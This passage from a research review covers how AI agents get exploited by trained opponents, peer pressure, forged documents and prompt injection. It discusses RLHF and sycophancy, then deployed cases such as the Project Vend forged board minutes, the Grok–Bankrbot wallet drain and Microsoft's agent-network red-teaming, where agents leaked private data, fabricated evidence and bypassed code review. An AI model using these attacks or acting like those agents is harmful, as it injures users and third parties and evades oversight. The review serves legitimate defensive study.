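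The results from the small learners also suggested that an opponent trained against a frozen cooperator would find its weakness and earn more than it would by cooperating. Trained opponents did find weaknesses in GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5 nano and two frozen Qwen bargainers. It is less certain that they earned more than the cooperative payoff in Trust-and-Split, where there was very little extra to gain. The evidence is clearer in bargaining if an equal split counts as cooperation, because the trained buyer took 84% of the surplus in completed deals and the most aggressive trained seller took more than 100%.

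So the main gridworld result recurs in language models, at least in small ones and in larger ones that reason little. None of the targets is among the leading models of late 2026. The gridworld agents could take the apples or leave the cleaning to others, but attackers that use language can also persuade a victim of something false, such as that scissors beats rock.

### Why a failed attack does not prove safety

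A successful attack proves that a weakness exists. A failed one shows only that this attacker, with this amount of training, did not find one. In symbols,

reward of the trained attacker ≤ reward of the best possible attacker,

and an experimenter usually measures only the left side. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which tested an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker in this way, accordingly treats the result as a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is.

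Stopping an opponent's training too early can make the target model look safe. An experimenter who stopped after 100 steps would have found the attack on GPT-OSS-120B but missed the one on GPT-5 nano. The trained buyer's reward also stopped rising for several updates before it improved again, and someone who saw only those updates might have concluded that the seller could not be exploited further.

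A weak attacker can also make agents seem safer than they are. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) trained agents for the Coin Game, the gridworld in which taking the other player's coin costs that player 2 points. Against a program that always took the nearest coin, these agents retaliated and scored close to zero, about the best they could do. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) tested agents trained by the same method against an opponent that searched through possible continuations of the game before moving. The opponent exploited them and earned more than it would have by cooperating fully.

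Newer language models have also been exploited in matching pennies, a game with no room for cooperation. Each player chooses heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The best strategy is to be unpredictable. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) predicted the choices of six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, from a sample of their earlier replies. An opponent using these predictions earned 16 to 56% more than it would have if both sides had played optimally.

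Giving the models a source of random numbers greatly reduced these gains, and the opponent no longer gained anything against Claude Haiku 5.5. But by the study's calculation, an opponent with perfect knowledge of that model's habits might still gain up to 14%.

An attacker trained only to raise its own score may also miss ways to harm the target that don't benefit the attacker. A saboteur would want to know about those, and finding them would require training an attacker to lower the target's score instead.

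Experimenters can also search for stronger exploiters. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a new exploiter in each of six rounds, then retrained their agent against the exploiters found so far. Each exploiter could see the agent's current strategy before choosing its own, an advantage real opponents would rarely have. The experiments used small networks in simple games, and the same approach would require far more computation with language models.

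It also helps to check that the attacker can succeed against a target known to be weak. The opponent in *Beyond Reasoning* did well against an early, poorly trained version of the Liar's Poker agent. The method that exploited GPT-OSS-120B failed in eight runs against agents trained with Advantage Alignment, the successor to LOLA. Those failures are better evidence of resistance because the method had worked on GPT-OSS-120B, but a stronger attacker might still succeed.

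## Does training for helpfulness cause the weakness?

Anthropic guessed that the model running its office shop was too willing to grant requests because it had been trained as a helpful assistant. If so, developers are creating the weakness and could avoid it by training differently. If base models are just as easy to exploit, developers would instead have to add resistance that those models lack.

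### The hypothesis and its two halves

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes collecting separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, two goals that often conflicted.

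The hypothesis therefore makes two separate predictions:

- **Helpfulness:** People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training rewards agreement. The agent then accepts a co-agent's claims and gives in to its requests.
- **Harmlessness:** Training discourages hostile behaviour, so the agent avoids threats and retaliation. It then keeps cooperating with a co-agent that has betrayed it.

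The claim about helpfulness grew out of research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with others at the expense of accuracy. Perez and colleagues described it in 2022. A year later, Sharma and colleagues found it in several model families and traced it partly to the human comparisons used in training, which favoured agreeable answers. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that collecting more comparisons can't fix this, because a rater who only picks the better of two answers can't record whether it was more accurate or just more agreeable.

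In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) apply the idea to bargaining. They suggest that an agent trained to be agreeable has an incentive to concede early or accept the other side's framing, whether or not that is a good move. They offer this as a possible explanation for early concessions in their experiments. But they compared two models under different negotiation rules, not one model before and after training, so their results can't confirm it.

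No study has directly tested whether harmlessness training contributes to the weakness, and its likely effect is less clear than that of helpfulness training. Harmlessness training also teaches a model to refuse, which should protect an agent from some demands. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models trained for each goal. The helpfulness model was better at recognising when a request deserved an answer, while the harmlessness model did better on tests that penalise misleading answers that look helpful. Harmlessness training might therefore make an agent harder to deceive, even if it also makes the agent more forgiving. However, reward models only grade answers, so these results are weak evidence of how an agent would bargain.

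### Comparing models before and after training

*Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) provides the strongest test of whether training for helpfulness causes the weakness. Its main subject, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered 400 four-option questions on history, government and philosophy. The study used only questions on which the model, without outside influence, gave the right answer a probability above 0.8.

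Three other small models each wrote a short argument for the same wrong answer. The tested model read the arguments and a closing line stating that the three models agreed, then had to choose a letter immediately. The experimenters examined its internal state just before it answered and counted a flip if that state was closer to the one typical of the wrong answer than to the one typical of the right answer. By this measure, the tested model flipped on 76% of questions.

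Kumarappan and Mujoo then compared base and instruction-tuned models from four families. The arguments came from named models or anonymous sources, or were presented as if the model being tested had written them earlier in the conversation. Each cell shows the base model's flip rate, then the instruction-tuned model's.

| Family | Named peers | Anonymous peers | Subject's own earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
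| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% → 76% | 91% → 81% | 100% → 98% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% → 87% | 74% → 57% | 96% → 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57% → 15% | 50% → 25% | 57% → 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5% → 8% | 8% → 11% | 92% → 43% |

The two figures in each cell are based on somewhat different sets of questions, because the base models were confident of fewer answers. On questions that both versions of a model knew, the base version flipped at least as often as the other version in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Both exceptions were in the Mistral family.

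These models had the weakness before any RLHF, so RLHF can't be its origin in them. Training did change how strong it was, though. With named peers, instruction tuning made Gemma much harder to mislead but made Mistral easier to mislead.

One objection is that base and instruction-tuned models may give the wrong answer for different reasons. After reading three times that the answer is A, a base model, which only continues text, may write A because such a text would probably continue that way, while an instruction-tuned model may write A to be agreeable. Kumarappan and Mujoo have some evidence against this. In Llama and Mistral, the wrong answer overtook the right one at nearly the same depth in the base and instruction-tuned networks, and in Gemma at exactly the same depth. This makes a shared mechanism more likely but doesn't prove it.

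### Where in the network the peers' arguments take effect

Llama-3.1-8B processes text in 32 layers, each of which passes an updated internal state to the next. To find where the peers' arguments took effect, Kumarappan and Mujoo used a method called activation patching:

1. They ran the instruction-tuned model on a question alone and saved its internal state at every layer.
2. They ran it again with the peers' arguments.
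3. During that second run, they replaced the state at one layer with the saved one and checked whether the right answer returned.

Replacing the state at layers 10 to 12 changed nothing, because later layers could still draw on the arguments. Replacing it at layer 14 restored part of the probability that the right answer had lost, and replacing it at layer 18 or later restored about 97%. The arguments therefore had nearly all their effect between layers 14 and 18. They acted mainly through attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier words. Mistral's instruction-tuned model gave almost the same result.

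The researchers also looked for features (patterns of activity inside the network) that changed under pressure. On 50 questions, restoring the features that pressure had weakened lowered the probability of the wrong answer by 16 percentage points, while undoing the changes in features that pressure had strengthened lowered it by only 2. This is some evidence that training doesn't install a separate habit of agreeing, because such a habit should have appeared among the strengthened features.

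### The channel, the consensus and one dissenter

How the arguments reached the model mattered more than how good they were. In another set of tests, the peers were told to write weak, almost nonsensical arguments. The table shows how often the instruction-tuned Llama flipped.

| Where the arguments appeared | Persuasive arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's message, from named peers | 76% | 30% |
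| In the model's own earlier turns | 98% | 93% |
| In the output of a software tool | 98% | 99.8% |

An agent that receives a co-agent's messages as tool output may therefore be especially easy to mislead.

Claimed agreement also had a large effect. With three anonymous arguments in the user's message, the model flipped on 36% of questions. Adding the claim that all three agreed raised this to 81%. Saying that "100 out of 100" sources agreed was less effective than saying "3 out of 3", which matched the number of arguments in the message.

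A single correct peer prevented most of the flips. When one of the three peers argued for the right answer, the flip rate fell from 76% to 5% in the user's message, from 98% to 25% in the model's own turns, and from 98% to 44% in tool output. A statement of disagreement with no argument achieved 80 to 90% of the benefit. Having one fewer liar explains at most part of the drop, because the flip rate in the user's message was still only 13 to 21% with three liars and one correct peer.

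A warning in the prompt to be sceptical of claims about what other models had said was less dependable. It lowered the flip rate from 76% to 11% when the attack cited named peers, but only from 64% to 50% when the attack was a plain assertion that mentioned no other models.

This defence works only if the dissenter is right, so the group needs at least one honest member that knows the answer. Many negotiations have no such member. For example, if a seller lies to a buyer about its costs, no third agent is there to object.

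### Can training amplify a tendency and also reduce it?

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that base models already tend to be agreeable and that RLHF strengthens this tendency. If raters tend to prefer a base model's agreeable answers, the reward model learns to reward agreement itself. This argument seems to conflict with Kumarappan and Mujoo's finding that instruction-tuned models usually flip no more often than base models.

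A formula from Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, shows how both can be true. In the standard theory, RLHF changes the probability of each answer as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β),

where a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the original. Suppose a base model accepts a false claim 30% of the time. If raters reward agreement enough to double the odds, the rate rises to 46%. If they reward accuracy enough to halve the odds, it falls to 18%. The same method can therefore increase agreement on matters of opinion, where raters may like to hear their own view, and reduce it on factual questions, where they can recognise a wrong answer.

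Supervised fine-tuning could also explain the conflict. An instruction-tuned model has usually gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so comparing it with its base model shows only their combined effect. Supervised fine-tuning might lower the flip rate, and RLHF might then raise it part of the way back.

### Why factual questions don't settle bargaining or retaliation

A quiz tests for false beliefs, but an agent can concede or forgive too much without believing anything false. Claims in a negotiation are also harder to check than quiz answers. A buyer, for example, usually can't check a seller's reservation price. Kumarappan and Mujoo ran a test in which a user insisted on a wrong answer with no peers involved. The model changed its answer on 34% of biology questions, which mostly require recall, and on 66% of questions that require calculation. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that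 a model resists better when it can easily check the claim against what it knows.

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) is the study of cooperation closest to this question. It tested seven families of small open models before fine-tuning, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same model played one another for 200 rounds. The table shows how often they cooperated when they could see the last forty rounds, averaged over the seven families.

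| Game | Base | After fine-tuning | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying to give the others a larger benefit | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Limiting use of a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Volunteering so that everyone benefits | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Contributing to a shared pool | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Joining a project that needs enough members | 87% | 76% | 78% |

The figures fall sharply at fine-tuning, before the later stage that may reward human approval. They should rise from left to right if this training made models too generous. The trained models also reacted more to history. Showing them forty past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by 8 points after fine-tuning and 11 points after further training, but by only about 1 point in the base models. Liu and colleagues suggest that players who cut back after a defection and are slow to resume cooperating can lead each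 other to cooperate even less, which would be the opposite of excessive forgiveness.

This evidence is limited. In the first game, base models gave 53 to 54% of the time, whether the others received 2.4 times what the giver gave up or only 1.1 times as much. That is close to the 50% expected from random choice, so their apparent generosity may partly be indifference to the payoffs. All the players in a group were also copies of one model, so no player set out to exploit the others.

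In a separate test, Liu and colleagues showed models scripted records of past play. In one record, only the model itself had cooperated, which is the situation needed to test forgiveness. But their main results average this record with six others, so we can't tell from those results how forgiving the models were.

Evidence from Shapira and colleagues points the other way. They compared 120 pairs of base and trained models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and repeated two-player games. Each model read a game up to the point of decision, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each choice. Base models matched the human choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In bargaining and price negotiation, the trained models did better in the first round, and the base models did better in later rounds, when there was a history to react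 to.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that training on approval moves models towards behaviour that people endorse and away from the bluffing and retaliation that people actually practise. This fits the harmlessness half of the hypothesis. However, a worse match with human behaviour doesn't show whether a trained model accepts too many bad offers or rejects too many good ones.

Instruction-tuned models also differ too much from one another for helpfulness training alone to explain their cooperation. *M-CARE* (2026) reports that Mistral 7B cooperated with its partner in every round of ten matches, while Llama 3.1 8B and its partner both cooperated in only 53% of rounds. The study concludes that RLHF is not the only source of cooperative behaviour and recommends comparing base and trained versions.

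The wording of a game may matter as much as the training. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four instruction-tuned models play the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. Without step-by-step reasoning, the three larger models cooperated in all 50 rounds, and the smallest defected almost every time. The larger models' unbroken cooperation disappeared when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". It also collapsed when they played the smallest model, so their cooperation was not unconditional.

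### Favours that no one rewards

Current models help co-agents when they have no reason to. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave two agents separate programming tasks in a shared set of files. One agent's task required a change to a file that the other owned. Under the rules, such requests went to a reviewer, but the reviewer was unavailable in most tasks. The owner could still make the change, although this bypassed the review and earned it nothing.

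| Model | Tasks in which the owner did the favour |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 67–70% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42–60% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 34–43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29% |

The ranges cover two versions of the experiment that differed in their warm-up tasks. In about half the favours, the owner volunteered, acting on a request addressed only to the reviewer. Owners explicitly refused in less than 4% of tasks. Those that didn't help usually either endorsed the change without making it or did nothing. In a second experiment with code from real projects, Claude did the favour most often, in 89% of tasks, so the ranking in the table did not hold across experiments.

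The helpers completed about 98% of their own tasks, so they lost almost nothing and were not exploited in the usual sense. The favours instead harmed other teams that relied on the same files but took no part in the conversation. In tasks where the obvious change would break another team's software, 44% of favours broke it, even though a safe alternative always existed. Claude almost always found the safe alternative.

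Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer lowered GPT-6 Luna's rate of favours from 86% to 61%. Favours continued because owners kept volunteering. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required stopped the favours completely.

The favours also depended on how much the owner had to give up. When Choudhury and colleagues cut the owner's limit from 15 turns to 8, the rate fell from 86% to 43%, and with 4 turns it fell to zero. The owners could still have helped in 4 turns, because explicitly telling them to help raised the rate to 87%. An agent that gives freely only when it loses little by giving might defend its money better than its time. The experiment can't show whether helpfulness training caused the favours, because it didn't include base models.

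### Agreeable personas and training for a single user

Prompting is an easier way to vary how agreeable an agent is. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, gave four small models 20 characters to play, such as a young woman who wants everyone to like her and "caves under pressure". Each character played 15-round matches of a prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4.1 mini.

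Characters written to be trusting and altruistic, and those written to be dutiful, were among the most consistently cooperative. But one player exploited the other in fewer than 11% of all rounds, and GPT-4.1 mini rarely did so. Agreeable characters therefore had few chances to be exploited, so the study links agreeableness to cooperation but barely tests whether it makes a character easier to exploit. A persona in a prompt may also affect behavior differently from a disposition acquired in training.

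Training could also weaken agents by preparing them for conversations with one user instead of a group. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025) studies agents that advise a group solving a puzzle. Common methods of preference training treat an agent's message as if it directly produced the result. But in a group, other members may misread the message, ignore it or use only part of it. Nath and colleagues prove that agents trained by these methods are optimal only if no one alters the effect of their messages.

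In one of their examples, a group must choose which of four cards (D, A, 4 and 7) to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The right choice is A and 7. An adviser might suggest turning over the odd-numbered card without adding that the 4 should not be turned over. The group could then turn over A, 7 and 4 and get the puzzle wrong, although the advice was sound.

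In the study's simulations, an adviser that allowed for such changes led groups to the right answer more often than advisers trained by the common methods. A greedy co-agent could similarly treat a conditional offer as unconditional. However, the group members all wanted to solve the puzzle, so the study didn't test deliberate misuse.

### The missing experiment

No one has yet trained the same model with and without each kind of feedback and then let an adversary try to exploit every version. This would take four versions, all starting from the same base model and the same supervised fine-tuning:

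| | No harmlessness training | Harmlessness training |
|---|---|---|
| **No helpfulness training** | Fine-tuning only | Harmlessness only |
| **Helpfulness training** | Helpfulness only | Both |

The fifth version would be the base model, with a few example games in its prompt to show the format. If the hypothesis is right, helpfulness training should make agents concede more and accept more false claims, and harmlessness training should raise their forgiveness rate.

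The experimenters would need to test each version against an ordinary co-agent as well as an adversary, to tell whether its loss to the adversary was larger after training than before. Fixed opponents would be enough to measure forgiveness. If the true forgiveness rates were 0.3 and 0.5, about 90 independent betrayals per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For bargaining, the experimenters should train a new attacker against each version, since an attacker trained only against the helpful version might miss the weaknesses of the others.

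Sadab and colleagues made a Qwen3-8B model more generous by training it only on conversations about persuasion, so training data can have this kind of effect. But ordinary helpfulness training covers much more than persuasion.

Outside researchers can't run the full comparison on the leading commercial models, because developers don't release the base versions. They could run it on small open models, and Anthropic has published the helpfulness comparisons from its 2022 work. But small models may respond differently to helpfulness training, so the companies that train the leading models are in the best position to find out whether it causes the weakness.

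## Agents that trade and communicate for real people

Agents also deal with one another outside experiments, in unscripted settings where money, belongings and private data are at stake. These settings reveal behaviour that a designer would not have thought to test. But they rarely include a comparison group, and it is often unclear who meant to deceive whom or how many attempts failed.

### Stronger and weaker agents in one market

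Project Deal, the market in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings, is unusual because it included a comparison. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The 186 deals mentioned earlier come from an all-Opus market, the only one in which goods changed hands. Participants learned which market was real only after completing a survey, and they could not intervene once trading began.

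The table compares the results of people with an Opus agent and people with a Haiku agent. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
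| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

Each price difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price. Both estimates are imprecise, and the p-values imply plausible ranges of roughly $0.25 to $5.10 for sellers and $0.50 to $4.40 for buyers. The prices also come only from completed deals, so Opus may have gained partly by finding better trading partners.

The same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several bidders pushed the price up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and settled for $35. Haiku's lower asking price accounts for $20 of the $30 difference, which fits the importance of opening prices in the bargaining experiments.

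These results show unequal skill rather than deception. Anthropic did not make the market especially adversarial, and it reports no agent lying to get a better price. One agent did invent a story about moving into a new home while arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, but it had nothing obvious to gain.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. That split could easily be chance, but a sample this small could also miss a real preference. If 65% of all users preferred the Opus result, a test with 28 people would detect that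 preference only about 30% of the time.

Instructions to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who gave such instructions sold their items for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference was about $1 and could have been chance. Buyers who wanted aggressive bargaining paid $0.56 more than others, which could also have been chance. The market was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the employees chose their own instructions, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In Microsoft's SocialReasoning-Bench, by contrast, instructions to press for the best outcome did help GPT-5.4.

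### A shopkeeper, its manager and forged minutes

Unlike the participants in Project Deal, many customers of the office shop in Anthropic's Project Vend set out to cheat the agent running it. In the project's second phase, Anthropic added a manager agent, titled CEO, that had to approve the shopkeeper's financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop revenue too.

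Anthropic thinks the manager shared the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same model. The debate experiments also suggest that agents that make the same mistakes do little to correct one another. Anthropic had more success when it made the shopkeeper look up prices and delivery times before answering a product request, and the shopkeeper's quotes became more realistic.

The shop also ran into problems that a simulation would probably have left out. Both agents were ready to sign a contract to supply onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When another employee reported thefts, the shopkeeper tried to hire that person as a security guard for less than California's minimum wage.

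In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try to manipulate a similar shop. One of them, Joanna Stern, describes the results in an article that To Vima republished. The first version of the agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, kept to its rules while only a handful of colleagues could talk to it, but then nearly 70 journalists joined. One persuaded the agent, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced a period of free goods. Another cited a made-up company rule and told it to stop charging, so it set every price to zero. The agent also bought a PlayStation 5 that someone had said was for marketing, and gave it away. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

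A second version, which used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had a manager agent, refused price cuts until a journalist produced a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that had never taken place. According to these, the board had suspended the manager's powers and all sales for profit. The shopkeeper passed this on to the manager, which accepted it after the two discussed it, and everything was free again.

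The deceivers in this episode were people, but another agent could have sent the same messages and documents. An agent can easily send 140 messages. It can also invent odd pretexts, as GPT-5.1 did in the coffee-bean experiment with strategies that another model had written. The last step, in which one deceived agent convinced another, is the most relevant. The manager had no evidence beyond a forgery and its subordinate's word.

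The journalists worked for the company that hosted the machine, so the agent had some reason to believe what they said about its rules and its board. That apparent authority may not carry over to a rival's agent, which would have to fake it first. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions its customers use, and that the long record of conversations may have made the agent lose track of its goals. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much either factor contributed.

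### One message in a network of agents

In Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), researchers attacked a live internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted in forums, sent messages and traded. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5, and had built up weeks of shared history.

In one test, a single malicious message reached all six agents in the group. Each agent disclosed its user's private data and chose another agent to pass the message to. The message circulated for more than twelve minutes and used over 100 model calls, which the victims' users had to pay for. The original account says there were more than 100 agents on the whole platform, but Huang and colleagues later gave that figure as the number of agents such messages had spread through.

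The researchers also used one agent to start a false rumour about another, and prompted a few others to support it. The thread drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted the rumour. Some agents invented evidence against the target. When one objected that the thread was a witch hunt, the others voted its comment down. In the quiz experiments, a single correct peer had prevented most errors, but agents there saw the peer's message alongside the others and could not vote it down.

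In another test, an agent revealed its user's medical schedule and a disability accommodation to a second agent, which passed them to the attacker. The second agent had no hostile aim and thought it was doing a helpful task. This kind of harm doesn't show up in an agent's earnings, and the victim may never learn who received the information.

When several accounts controlled by one attacker vouched for each other, many agents accepted this as confirmation, but some refused, one of them saying that "a chorus is not a credential". A few agents also began posting warnings without being told to, and others later used similar wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

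Twenty AI researchers found similar weaknesses in two weeks of testing agents that had email accounts, chat and control of computers. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) documents eleven cases, including agents that obeyed people who did not own them and unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another. Both studies show that such failures can happen in working systems, but they are collections of cases, so they don't show what share of attacks succeed. The researchers also planned the attacks, so the cases don't show how often agents would face them in ordinary use.

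### Who is behind a deceptive post?

Moltbook, a social network for agents that Meta bought in March 2026, provides far more data on unplanned behaviour. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers nine days of activity by 27,269 agents. Of the attacks the researchers identified, 31.9% were social engineering (manipulating a target by persuasion) and 3.7% were prompt injection (planting instructions for a model to follow). They conclude that social engineering works far better, but these figures measure only how common each kind of attack was.

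Adversarial posts drew six times as much engagement as normal ones. This is weak evidence that agents believed them, because 88.8% of all comments were shallow, and an agent may reply to a scam to mock it or warn others.

Over a longer period, *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) collected 9,247 posts containing prompt injection. Another 50,926 showed signs of pump-and-dump schemes, in which promoters talk up an asset to sell it at a higher price. The archive does not record whether any agent followed the instructions or bought the assets.

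It is also unclear how many of the deceivers were agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found 7,179 hostile or manipulative posts from two apparent spam campaigns on 31 January 2026. Moltbook did not yet test whether accounts belonged to agents, and people could post through an agent's account with a simple program. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see whether a person is steering an agent. A fraudulent post might therefore come from an agent pursuing a goal in a way its owner never intended, an agent following its owner's orders, or a person with a script. Only the first would be evidence that agents start deceiving one another on their own, though the victim loses the same amount in each case.

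### Documented losses

The closest thing to a documented loss between deployed agents occurred in May 2026 and involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and Bankrbot, an agent that trades cryptocurrency. A user of the social network X reportedly got Grok to relay a disguised instruction to Bankrbot, which then transferred tokens from Grok's wallet, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the tokens' value at $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr, the company behind Bankrbot, said about 80% of the funds had come back and the rest was in dispute, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

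A person planned this deception, and Grok only passed it on. But Bankrbot acted on Grok's message because Grok controlled the wallet, much as the shop's manager accepted forged minutes from its own shopkeeper. An agent that checks only who sent a message has no protection when someone has deceived the sender.

News coverage from autumn 2026 contains warnings about shopping agents but no documented loss that one agent caused by deceiving another. In September, a group of banks cautioned that shopping agents could increase scams and fraud (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). In November, CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reported that agents often can't tell copies of online shops from the real ones. The deception in that case comes from a website, which doesn't negotiate with the agent or adapt its content to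 it.

*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published on 2 December by the British research institute RUSI, discusses a hypothetical agent that pays a fraudster's invoice. In its real case, ChatGPT included copycat websites of a defunct shoe shop in its answers to shoppers.

The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that agents rarely deceive one another successfully. The participants in Project Deal did not notice that they had received worse prices, and a user whose agent overpaid because of a lie might not notice either. Victims may also have little reason to report a loss if they cannot get a refund. According to RUSI, UK banks must promptly refund payments that a customer did not authorise, and a separate scheme covers people tricked by fraudsters into paying. A deceived agent's payment may not count as unauthorised, because the customer authorised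 the agent to pay, and the scheme's rules do not specify whether they apply when a fraudster tricks software.

Deceptive agents may also have had few opportunities so far. AI agents' share of searches at the British department store John Lewis had risen to 2.5%, from 0.3% a year earlier, and many of the sellers those agents meet are ordinary websites rather than other agents. Estimating how often agents lose money to deceptive co-agents would require counting both attempts and losses on the same platform. The Moltbook archives record only attempts, and incident databases record only losses that someone noticed and reported.

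## Can agents tell whom to trust?

An agent with calibrated vigilance bases its trust in each co-agent on that co-agent's reliability, so it resists cheats without refusing honest partners. A model can fail at both, trusting cheats too readily and turning honest partners away.

### A decision with two possible errors

Suppose an honest deal earns an agent 3 points, a betrayal costs it 5, and refusing earns nothing. If p is the probability that the partner is honest, cooperating earns on average

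3p − 5(1 − p) = 8p − 5.

An agent loses 5 points if it trusts a cheat and misses out on 3 if it refuses an honest partner. If the partner is honest with probability p, the expected gain from trusting is 3p − 5(1 − p), which is positive only if p exceeds 5/8, or 62.5%.

Now suppose 80% of cheats show a warning sign, but so do 20% of honest partners. The table gives the agent's average points per offer.

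| Honest partners | Trust everyone | Refuse everyone | Refuse at the warning sign | Know for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −2.60 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 50% | −1.00 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.50 |
| 70% | 0.60 | 0 | 1.38 | 2.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0 | 2.06 | 2.70 |

When 90% of partners are honest, the agent does better by ignoring the sign. Among 100 partners, heeding it would mean refusing 18 honest ones to avoid 8 cheats, losing 54 points to save 40. Heeding the sign helps only when about 29% to 87% of partners are honest. An agent tuned to resist the adversaries in a test could therefore be too suspicious for a market with few cheats.

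The table also shows how much an agent would gain from a perfect check on its partner. When 90% of partners are honest, the check adds at most 0.50 points over trusting everyone. The gain is 1.88 points at the 62.5% threshold and only 0.05 at 99%. Checking therefore helps most when the agent is undecided about whether to trust, and very little with a partner already proven honest.

### How far one betrayal should shift trust

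Honest partners sometimes break a deal by mistake, and cheats sometimes keep one to avoid suspicion. If honest partners keep 90% of their deals and cheats keep 30%, a cheat is seven times as likely to break a deal. A broken deal therefore divides the odds that the partner is honest by seven, and a kept deal triples them. The table shows the chance that the partner keeps the next deal, which must exceed 62.5% for cooperation to be worthwhile.

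| What the agent has seen | 90% of partners honest | 80% of partners honest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 84% | 78% |
| One broken deal | 64% | 52% |
| Two broken deals | 39% | 35% |
| One broken deal, then one kept | 78% | 68% |
| Five kept deals, then one broken | 90% | 90% |

After one broken deal, cooperation is still barely worthwhile if 90% of partners are honest, but not if 80% are. At 80%, a single kept deal would restore enough trust to cooperate, but an agent that refuses to deal will never see one. The agent might do better to risk a small deal to learn more.

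The last row assumes that cheats break deals at random. A cheat that plans to keep five deals and break the sixth looks exactly like an honest partner until then. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a related distinction between believing that a partner is competent and believing that it is willing to cooperate. Unlike an incompetent partner, a cheat can choose to fail only when the stakes are high. Most tests of trust between agents use partners that are merely incompetent.

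### Telling a correction from a manipulation

A vigilant model should give way to a user who is right and resist one who is wrong. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of failure in seven models. A simulated user argued for a wrong answer to questions that a model consistently answered correctly, and for the right answer to questions it consistently got wrong.

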